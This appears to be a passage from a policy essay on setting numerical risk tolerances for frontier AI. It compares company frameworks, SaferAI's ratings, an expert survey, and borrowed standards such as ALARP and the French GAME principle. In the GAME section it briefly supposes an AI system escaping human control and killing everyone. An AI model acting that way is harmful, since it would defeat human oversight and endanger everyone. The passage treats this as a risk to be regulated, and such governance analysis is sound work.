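| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage | Possible shutdown if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million |
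| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High or Critical capability | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion, at 1,000 deaths |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" | None, without a number of deaths |
| EU Code of Practice | Set by the developer | "Acceptable" under the developer's own criteria | None, without a number of deaths |

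Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 51 people. That risk is far below the British limit but about 25 times the Dutch one. A Californian court would have only the word "material" to judge it by. That word may eventually acquire a numerical meaning, as "significant" did after the Supreme Court's benzene ruling.

A court may not get the chance soon, because SB 53 mostly regulates disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, so California will enforce whatever limit a company has chosen. A vague framework is harder to violate, but it also gives the company less to show investors and regulators elsewhere.

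### How SaferAI rated the frameworks

At SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company frameworks from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fell into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company. One researcher scored the first three areas and another the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

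| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, which includes risk tolerance. Companies can copy audit committees from banks, but no one has a finished method of AI risk analysis.

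Scores for setting a tolerance were among the worst. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others got less than 10%. Meta did best because it describes in words the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company combined a probability with a severity, and none documented how it chose its tolerance. Almost all scored zero for explaining why they depart from other industries' norms. Some companies borrowed only the form of a risk calculation. NVIDIA, for example, multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, much as engineers do when ranking the ways a machine can fail, but doesn't appear to connect the scores to particular disasters.

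The percentages are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. SaferAI derived the criteria from its own proposed framework, so a high score means that a company's document resembles that proposal. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, and they rated the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 rewrite. These limitations don't undermine the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

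### Proposals that borrow more

Campos and colleagues, whose framework supplied those criteria, want companies to set a risk tolerance first. The company then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a measurable sign of protection, such as how often its safeguards stop an attacker. For a given level of danger, it uses a model of the risk to work out how strong the protection must be to stay within its tolerance.

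For example, suppose the tolerance is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a mass poisoning, and that a model would raise the chance to 1 in 100 if anyone could use it freely. If the risk is proportional to how often the safeguards fail, they may fail at most 1% of the time:

0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01

If a better model would raise the chance to 1 in 20, the safeguards may fail only 0.2% of the time:

0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002

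Without the first number, neither calculation is possible. A company can still demand "strong" safeguards for a "dangerous" model, but it can't tell whether they are strong enough. Most of this work can happen before a model exists, and Campos and colleagues use this point to answer the worry that risk management would delay releases.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, ask for less precision. They recommend leaving wide safety margins, comparing risks with a suitable baseline and consulting many groups, and they would accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They set no standard likelihood for any outcome. They also count large-scale discrimination and unwelcome changes to a society's values as possible intolerable risks. Those harms may be serious, but regulators of reactors and aircraft have no figures for them, so including them takes the proposal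 further from the precedents.

Touzet and colleagues borrow a division of labour from the five industries they surveyed. In one arrangement they describe, developers model the risks, independent experts audit that modelling, and a regulator compares the results with a tolerance set in advance. A capability score would be one input to this process, since it measures a source of danger rather than the resulting harm. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave the tolerance to policymakers. Behrens and Özcan find the same division in the industries they studied, where governments define acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet it. They also point out that such rules tend to arrive late. The United States passed a safety law for federal dams only in 1978, after several had failed.

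Anterola and colleagues work in the opposite direction and try to estimate the harm that companies' existing thresholds imply. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage per success cause $1 billion of damage. If AI raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the damage is $1.8 billion, so AI adds $800 million.

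The real inputs are much less certain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the other inputs as illustrations, and found too little evidence to propose any figure for biological attacks. They use California's $1 billion as a benchmark, but warn that the law's figure applies to damage from one incident, while their model measures damage over a year. A developer that treated the statutory figure as a yearly allowance would be using a definition of catastrophe as a risk tolerance, which no legislature had approved.

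### What experts think of borrowing

In the autumn of 2024, researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI questioned experts for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

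| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
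| Risk thresholds should draw on thresholds from other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment | 0.00 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts mildly favoured borrowing limits from other industries, but their worry that those limits wouldn't fit was slightly stronger. The two views are consistent if another industry's limit is treated as a starting point. The most popular import from safety regulation was HSE's three-zone structure, with support for both a broadly acceptable level (0.91) and an ALARP zone above it (0.90).

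The survey is weaker evidence on whether AI should have thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Respondents from companies were less supportive than other respondents of deriving capability thresholds from a level of risk, averaging −0.08 against 0.70. Deriving thresholds this way would require companies to reveal what risk they accept.

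### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West think the borrowing has done harm. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations took the words of safety engineering, changed what they meant, and used them to suggest a rigour the companies had not achieved. No public body had agreed on a risk tolerance for AI, so the argument that America must stay ahead of China took the place of one. As a result, the people who build the technology decided how much danger everyone else should accept. Starr, whose work Khlaaf and Myers West use as their model, thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends once he has measured the risk.

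The best example is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Someone has already set the limit for what is acceptable, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set the target for its safeguards. If a company uses the same argument to set the limit and to show that its system meets it, the argument can hardly fail.

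They contrast this with the safety integrity levels that engineers assign to protective equipment. At the second of four levels, a device may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed. None of the frameworks in SaferAI's rating had a comparable figure, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model may succeed. Such a figure would need care, because an attacker, unlike a random fault in a shut-off valve, can look for weaknesses and keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 63%.

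Later events support part of the criticism. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes a pause depend on its lead over competitors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they blame concern about extinction. Russell's fear of extinction leads him to demand stricter limits than nuclear regulators do, and he wants to ban the systems that the race is meant to produce. Khlaaf and Myers West also idealise the older industries when they attribute those industries' thresholds largely to broad democratic deliberation. The NRC chose its 0.1% by judgement, and aviation regulators arbitrarily assumed 100 failure conditions. But these regulators were public bodies and had to defend their choices to people other than shareholders.

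### Why the drafters left out the number

The usual defence is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough for a numerical limit to work. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very wide range instead of a clear line. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds must focus on what regulators can measure, even where they can't fully measure the underlying risk. Google DeepMind similarly explains that it has no acceptance criteria for misaligned AI because its thresholds there are still exploratory. Cohere leaves out AI autonomy altogether because it considers the research on how autonomy would cause harm too immature.

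Risk estimates can vary widely between teams, which is a good reason not to make a company's licence depend on its own estimate. If one team puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million, a limit of 1 in 100,000 mainly rewards the company that hires the second team. The results of capability tests are harder to dispute, although a company can still choose easy tests.

Doubt about risk estimates is a fairly weak reason for having no stated tolerance. A speed limit is useful even to a driver with a poor speedometer, because he can slow down when he seems to be far above it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had similar doubts about its own estimates, but it still published safety goals and uses its core-damage figure as a guide instead of a licensing standard. AI regulators could do the same without claiming to measure the risk precisely.

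OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory, "capability-based" safety regulation, though not for a limit on risk (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Congress could still state in such a law what chance of catastrophe the capability thresholds are meant to prevent. Outsiders could then argue about whether the thresholds were in the right place, which is hard to do while each company keeps its risk tolerance private.

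## Whether inconsistent regulation leaves AI without a defensible standard

If Congress did write a tolerable chance of catastrophe into law, it would have to get the number from somewhere, and the obvious sources contradict each other. The British and Swiss limits on large accidents, for example, can give opposite verdicts on the same risk. A sceptic can turn such conflicts into a general argument against borrowed limits:

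1. The tolerances that regulators apply to other hazards conflict, so some permit a risk that others forbid.
2. No neutral rule picks out one of them as the right guide for AI.
3. A limit is arbitrary if nothing but preference explains why regulators chose it over its rivals.
4. Any limit for AI drawn from these precedents is therefore arbitrary.

This can be called the no-anchor argument, because on this view nothing fixes the limit. It applies only to limits borrowed from other safety regulation. To show that AI can have no defensible standard at all, the sceptic must also argue that every standard has to be borrowed.

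### Doubts about a universal limit

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff has defended something close to the first two premises. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a critical guide, for the NRC while it was working on its safety goals. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued that people might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" altogether. People choose between courses of action, some of which carry risks, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A driver who overtakes a slow car accepts more danger to save time, and the same driver may delay a trip home until long after the bars close, giving up time for safety. Neither choice reveals a fixed level of risk that she would accept everywhere.

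Fischhoff thought the same was true of governments. After the vinyl chloride ruling of 1987, the EPA surveyed the risks society faces and the standards various institutions apply to them. It found no level of risk that was acceptable in all cases and under every programme. Fischhoff called this an ominous sign for anyone looking for a universal number, but he didn't think it discredited the regulators. He wrote that it would have been "a serious indictment of our regulatory processes" if the survey had found them making the same demands of very different technologies.

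Kent also denies that any agreed set of principles can settle policy in every case. "Politics do not form a subset of mathematics", he writes, and he doubts that people will ever agree on a single figure, such as 10⁻²⁰, below which a risk of global catastrophe stops mattering.

Neither Kent nor Fischhoff accepts the sceptic's conclusion. Kent still proposed a limit, and Fischhoff proposed a different kind of standard. The EPA didn't accept the conclusion either. A year after publishing the survey's finding, it chose a level for its benzene rule and gave reasons. An agency can evidently admit that the precedents conflict and still set a limit it is prepared to defend.

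### Consistency has no preferred direction

The sceptic's argument is stronger against people who rely on consistency alone, because consistency requires two limits to match but doesn't determine which of them should change.

Suppose a country lets dams expose people living nearby to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year, but holds gas depots to 1 in a million. Each kind of site endangers 10,000 people, and each is exactly at its limit. The dams then cause one expected death a year and the depots cause 0.01, for a total of 1.01. The government can make the limits match in several ways:

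- It can level up, by holding dams to 1 in a million. Expected deaths fall to 0.02 a year.
- It can level down, by allowing depots 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise to 2 a year.
- It can set both limits at 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths fall to 0.2 a year.

All of these are consistent, though the worst causes a hundred times as many deaths as the best. Anyone arguing for levelling up has to show that the depots' limit is worth its cost or that the dams' limit was never justified, and anyone arguing for levelling down has to show that the depots' limit wastes money or blocks something valuable.

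Costs can also justify the original mismatch. Suppose that bringing the dams down to 1 in a million would cost $100 million and prevent 0.99 deaths each year, and that the depots meet their strict limit for $2 million a year. Protecting people from the dams would then cost about $101 million per death prevented, compared with about $2 million for the depots. A regulator who values every life at $10 million would leave both limits where they are. That regulator applies the same value of life to both hazards, so the policy is consistent by that measure even though the permitted levels of risk differ.

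Both sides of the AI debate therefore need a premise that an appeal to consistency can't establish. Russell's argument works only if the nuclear limit is about right, or at least not far too strict. His opponents have to assume that society tolerates the risks of cars and old power plants because of a considered judgement rather than neglect. A government could also make its rules for reactors and frontier models consistent by abolishing the limits on reactors. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that people who appeal to consistency already believe some of the existing limits are justified.

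The demand for consistency is still useful. If two hazards differ in no relevant way but their limits are far apart, at least one limit is wrong, and a regulator who wants to keep both owes the public an explanation. Kent considers such comparisons indispensable for exposing inconsistencies, though they don't show how to remove them.

### Differences that regulators can explain

Many differences between limits aren't conflicts, though the first premise of the no-anchor argument treats every difference as one. Based on its survey, the EPA listed considerations that may affect whether a risk is acceptable: how certain, severe and reversible the harm is, how familiar people are with it, whether they chose it, whether anyone compensates them, what benefits the activity brings, and what the alternatives offer. A strict limit for a reactor is consistent with a loose one for a ski slope if these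 considerations explain the difference.

The list also gives some guidance on AI. Severity, irreversibility and the lack of consent all favour a limit at the strict end. The benefits of AI, and perhaps the uncertainty about whether the danger is real, favour a looser one. The list can't settle how strict the limit should be, because the EPA didn't weight the considerations.

Some differences are hard to explain, though. At 1,000 deaths, the British upper limit for transporting dangerous goods is 10,000 times looser than the Dutch one. The Dutch apply their limit to each kilometre of route, but that explains only part of the gap. A tanker of chlorine is equally dangerous in both countries, and population density can't be the reason because both limits already depend on the number of people killed. Perhaps Dutch voters dislike disasters more than British voters do, or officials in the two countries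 made different guesses. The sceptic's first premise is therefore true of part of the evidence, including the limits on large accidents, which matter most for AI.

### What the precedents jointly forbid

Conflicting limits can still lead to the same answer to a particular question. Doctors who disagree about whether the safe dose of a drug is 5 milligrams or 50 can all agree that 5 grams is an overdose. Similarly, for each level of AI risk, one can check whether all precedents forbid it, only some do, or none do. If all do, the verdict doesn't depend on which precedent a regulator picks, so the second premise no longer matters.

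The precedents for this test are the limits that protect the public from British industry, American reactors, aircraft failures and Dutch chemical plants, each converted into a yearly probability of extinction. They range from 10⁻⁴ for the loosest, HSE's upper limit on individual risk, to about 10⁻²³ for the strictest, the Dutch line for chemical plants. The economic models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner are a separate group because they derive a tolerable risk from AI's benefits and no regulator has adopted them.

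| Yearly risk of extinction | Safety precedents alone | With the economic models included |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All forbid it | All forbid it, on the models' main assumptions |
| 1% | All forbid it | Split |
| 10⁻⁴ | Split: HSE's upper limit tolerates it if it is as low as reasonably practicable, and the rest forbid it | Split |
| 10⁻⁸ | Split: limits on individual risk permit it, and limits that tighten with the number of deaths forbid it | Split |

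A yearly risk of 10% is 1,000 times HSE's upper limit. It also fails Jones's rule for when to run an AI, which would permit a 10% risk only if AI made incomes grow by 60% a year. The case against a 10% risk is weaker if the risk is taken only once. For faster growth alone, Jones's least cautious planner would accept that one-time risk, but his more cautious planners would refuse it.

At 1% a year, the safety precedents all still forbid the risk, which is 100 times what the loosest of them allows, but the economic models disagree with each other. Jones's rule lets the planner run the AI for anything from about two years to 40, depending on how averse to risk she is. Growiec and Prettner's baseline planner would refuse, because a single year's risk is more than three times the 0.28% she would accept in total. This is the most important row in the table, because Hubinger's estimate of the risk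 comes to about 1% a year. If that estimate is right, every safety precedent forbids the risk, but not every serious method of weighing risk does.

A risk of 10⁻⁴ equals HSE's upper limit and exceeds all the other safety precedents. It would easily be acceptable under the economic models, at least for some years.

A risk of 10⁻⁸ is 50 times lower than the NRC's goal for prompt deaths, but 8,000 times higher than HSE's criterion for large accidents if that criterion tightens in proportion to the number of deaths. Two people could agree to treat AI exactly like British industry and still disagree about this risk, because one considers the danger to each person and the other considers the size of the disaster.

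No precedent forbids a risk below about 10⁻²³ a year, but nobody could ever show that a model's risk was that low. Between that level and 10⁻⁴, a range of nearly nineteen orders of magnitude, whether a risk is acceptable depends on which precedent is chosen and how it is extended. The no-anchor argument is sound throughout that range but fails above it. Several people who run AI companies have put the risk above 10⁻⁴, though their estimates are unreliable.

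When every precedent leads to the same verdict, the sceptic's complaint about choosing among them doesn't apply. But their agreement isn't evidence that the verdict is correct. Regulators copied many of their limits from one another, so many precedents could share the same mistake.

### Standards that rest on procedure

Regulators can also justify a standard by how they reach it. Fischhoff observed that people legitimately care as much about how officials make a decision as about the decision itself. He warned that offering analysis in place of an acceptable political process will only make a controversy worse.

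The Brookhaven collider shows what can go wrong without such a process. In the first version of their paper, the physicists who assessed the collider wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". No one had decided beforehand what margin was needed. Kent understood that the American government authorised the experiments partly on the basis of that version, and he knew of no attempt to get new authorisation after the physicists withdrew the remark. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. He warned that when scientists announce that a risk seems fairly low without comparing it with a limit set earlier, the public may reasonably see the announcement as public relations.

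Setting the limit first is also ordinary practice in risk management. In the process Ziosi and colleagues take from international standards, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies or analyses any particular danger. Koessler and colleagues recommend the same for AI, because a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. They add that benefits should count when regulators set the limit, but not when someone applies it. Otherwise a company could cite its product's benefits each time it exceeded the limit.

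They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to set the limit, since most of the harm would fall on outsiders. The limit needn't be a strict rule. A company that exceeded it might have to test more thoroughly, or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto a release. A rough figure can be good enough for this, even if it would be a poor basis for an automatic ban.

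ALARP is procedural too, in that it asks what more a developer could do. Suppose a model has a yearly chance of 2 in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, and a new safeguard would halve it:

1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths prevented a year

If a life is valued at $10 million, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year. The developer would have to install it if it cost $50 million a year but could refuse if it cost $5 billion. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a risk of 2 in 100,000 is tolerable in itself, but it does have to estimate how much the safeguard reduces the risk, which is sometimes easier than estimating the whole risk.

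Fischhoff's own standard has no fixed number either. He proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, only the total matters. Suppose a technology is worth $1,000 to each of nine people but exposes a tenth person to a risk she would need $2,000 to accept. The net benefit is $7,000, so the technology passes a cost-benefit test. It fails Fischhoff's test unless the nine actually compensate the tenth. He thought people had good reason not to rely on compensation that the winners could pay but don't have to. Compensation could take forms other than money, such as a reduction in some other risk.

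Applied literally to frontier AI, this standard would let a single person block the technology if they gained nothing from it and faced even a tiny added risk of death. Fischhoff accepted that the principle needed compromises to be workable, and that nobody could interview everyone about everything. He wanted the test to create a presumption that either side could dispute. The developers of a technology that failed would have to offer better terms to the people it harmed or show why it deserved an exception, and opponents of one that passed would have to explain why it should face a tougher standard. This is still demanding for AI developers, since many of the people they put at risk have no access to their products and never will.

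### Globally at least equivalent

A regulator can avoid setting an absolute figure for acceptable risk by forbidding any overall loss of safety. French law applies such a rule to automated road transport. The rule is called GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent", and closely resembles the GAMAB principle used on railways. It requires the overall safety of passengers, staff and everyone else to be at least equal to the existing level or to that of comparable systems. The *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how operators can show this for automated vehicles that carry people or goods. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) does the same for guided public transport.

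The word "overall" seems to let an operator offset one danger against another. Suppose the buses on a route cause 0.03 passenger deaths and 0.07 pedestrian deaths a year, and the automated shuttles that replace them would cause 0.05 and 0.03. Total deaths would fall from 0.10 to 0.08, so the shuttles would be safer overall even though passengers would be worse off, and nobody would have to decide how many deaths a bus route may cause to reach that conclusion.

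A similar rule for AI would require each developer to leave the world at least as safe as it was. Suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people is 1 in 1,000. A model raises that chance by 1 in 10,000 by helping attackers and lowers it by 2 in 10,000 by speeding up vaccine design. The chance falls to 9 in 10,000, so the model passes, and no one has had to decide what risk of pandemics is tolerable.

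This works less well for a danger that AI itself creates. Before AI there was no chance that an AI system would escape human control and kill everyone, so a developer would have to offset any such chance by reducing some other risk. It might claim to do this by preventing pandemics, but the regulator would then have to decide how many billion-death pandemics are as bad as one extinction. The answer is eight if badness rises in proportion to the number of deaths, and 64 if it rises with the square of that number, as the Dutch line implies. The regulator would therefore still have to settle how much worse larger death tolls are, which is the question that divides the precedents at 10⁻⁸.

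The French rule also covers less than an AI regulator would need. STRMTG's 2025 guide leaves out vandalism and suspicious packages and assigns cyberattacks to a separate analysis, so the comparison with existing transport mostly concerns accidents. If no comparable system exists, the law lets the operator rely on a specific safety study that follows accepted engineering practice. Similarly, according to Global Railway Review, railway engineers estimate the risk explicitly if they can't judge it by comparison with an equivalent system or by the other standard method. For dangerous technical faults, they compare the estimate with agreed upper limits on the failure rate. A frontier model has no close equivalent, so its developer would probably need a specific study or explicit estimate from the start, and AI has no agreed failure rate to compare the estimate with.

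### The sceptic's rejoinders

A sceptic can answer that the agreement test only moves the arbitrary choice to the selection of precedents. The list above contains only limits for members of the public, and looser ones exist for people who choose their risks. For example, the Dutch flood committee's factor for mountain climbing implies a tolerable yearly risk of 1 in 100. If the list included that figure, a 1% risk from AI would no longer exceed the limit in every precedent.

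The climbers chose to climb, which is a good reason to leave them out. Anyone can state that reason before looking at the numbers, and the EPA's list of considerations includes it. Choosing a list for stated reasons is much less arbitrary than choosing a number. It also affects the result less, since even the climbers' limit forbids a yearly risk of 10%.

The economic models are harder to exclude. They start from a value of life that American regulators use, and they account for benefits, which Fischhoff thought any logically defensible regulation must do. But no regulator has used that value to justify a 1% chance of killing everyone. HSE's cap on individual risk would rule out a 1% risk before anyone considered its benefits. The FDA has no such cap, but patients can refuse a drug. These are reasons to give the models less weight than the safety limits on this question, but an economist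 could reasonably reject these reasons, so the sceptic has a point when the risk is 1%.

A different objection to procedures is that they need a stopping point. Ziosi and colleagues describe the last stage of risk management as reducing the risk until it is acceptable, so a developer who follows every earlier stage still needs to know what "acceptable" means. Applying ALARP requires a value of life and some idea of what counts as grossly disproportionate. A public authority that sets a limit in advance faces the same conflicting precedents as everyone else when choosing it.

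The objection is correct, but it also applies to many laws that most people accept. No argument shows that people become adults at 18 rather than 17 or 19. A country needs some age, every age in that range is reasonable, and a legislature has the authority to choose. An AI limit could be defensible in the same way, but the comparison is weaker because the range of possible limits is much wider. Moving the age of adulthood by a year changes fairly little, whereas moving an AI limit from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ might determine whether anyone may build frontier models. A legislature choosing from such a wide range would need to explain its choice publicly and expect to revise it.

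The no-anchor argument also doesn't favour leaving AI without a limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable every time they train or release a model, usually without stating a figure. Those implicit limits have no more basis in the precedents than an explicit one would, and the people who set them profit from setting them high. Fischhoff asked readers to judge his proposal partly by how it compared with existing practice. By that test, even a somewhat arbitrary limit could be a considerable improvement if a public body chose it, published it in advance and had to defend it.
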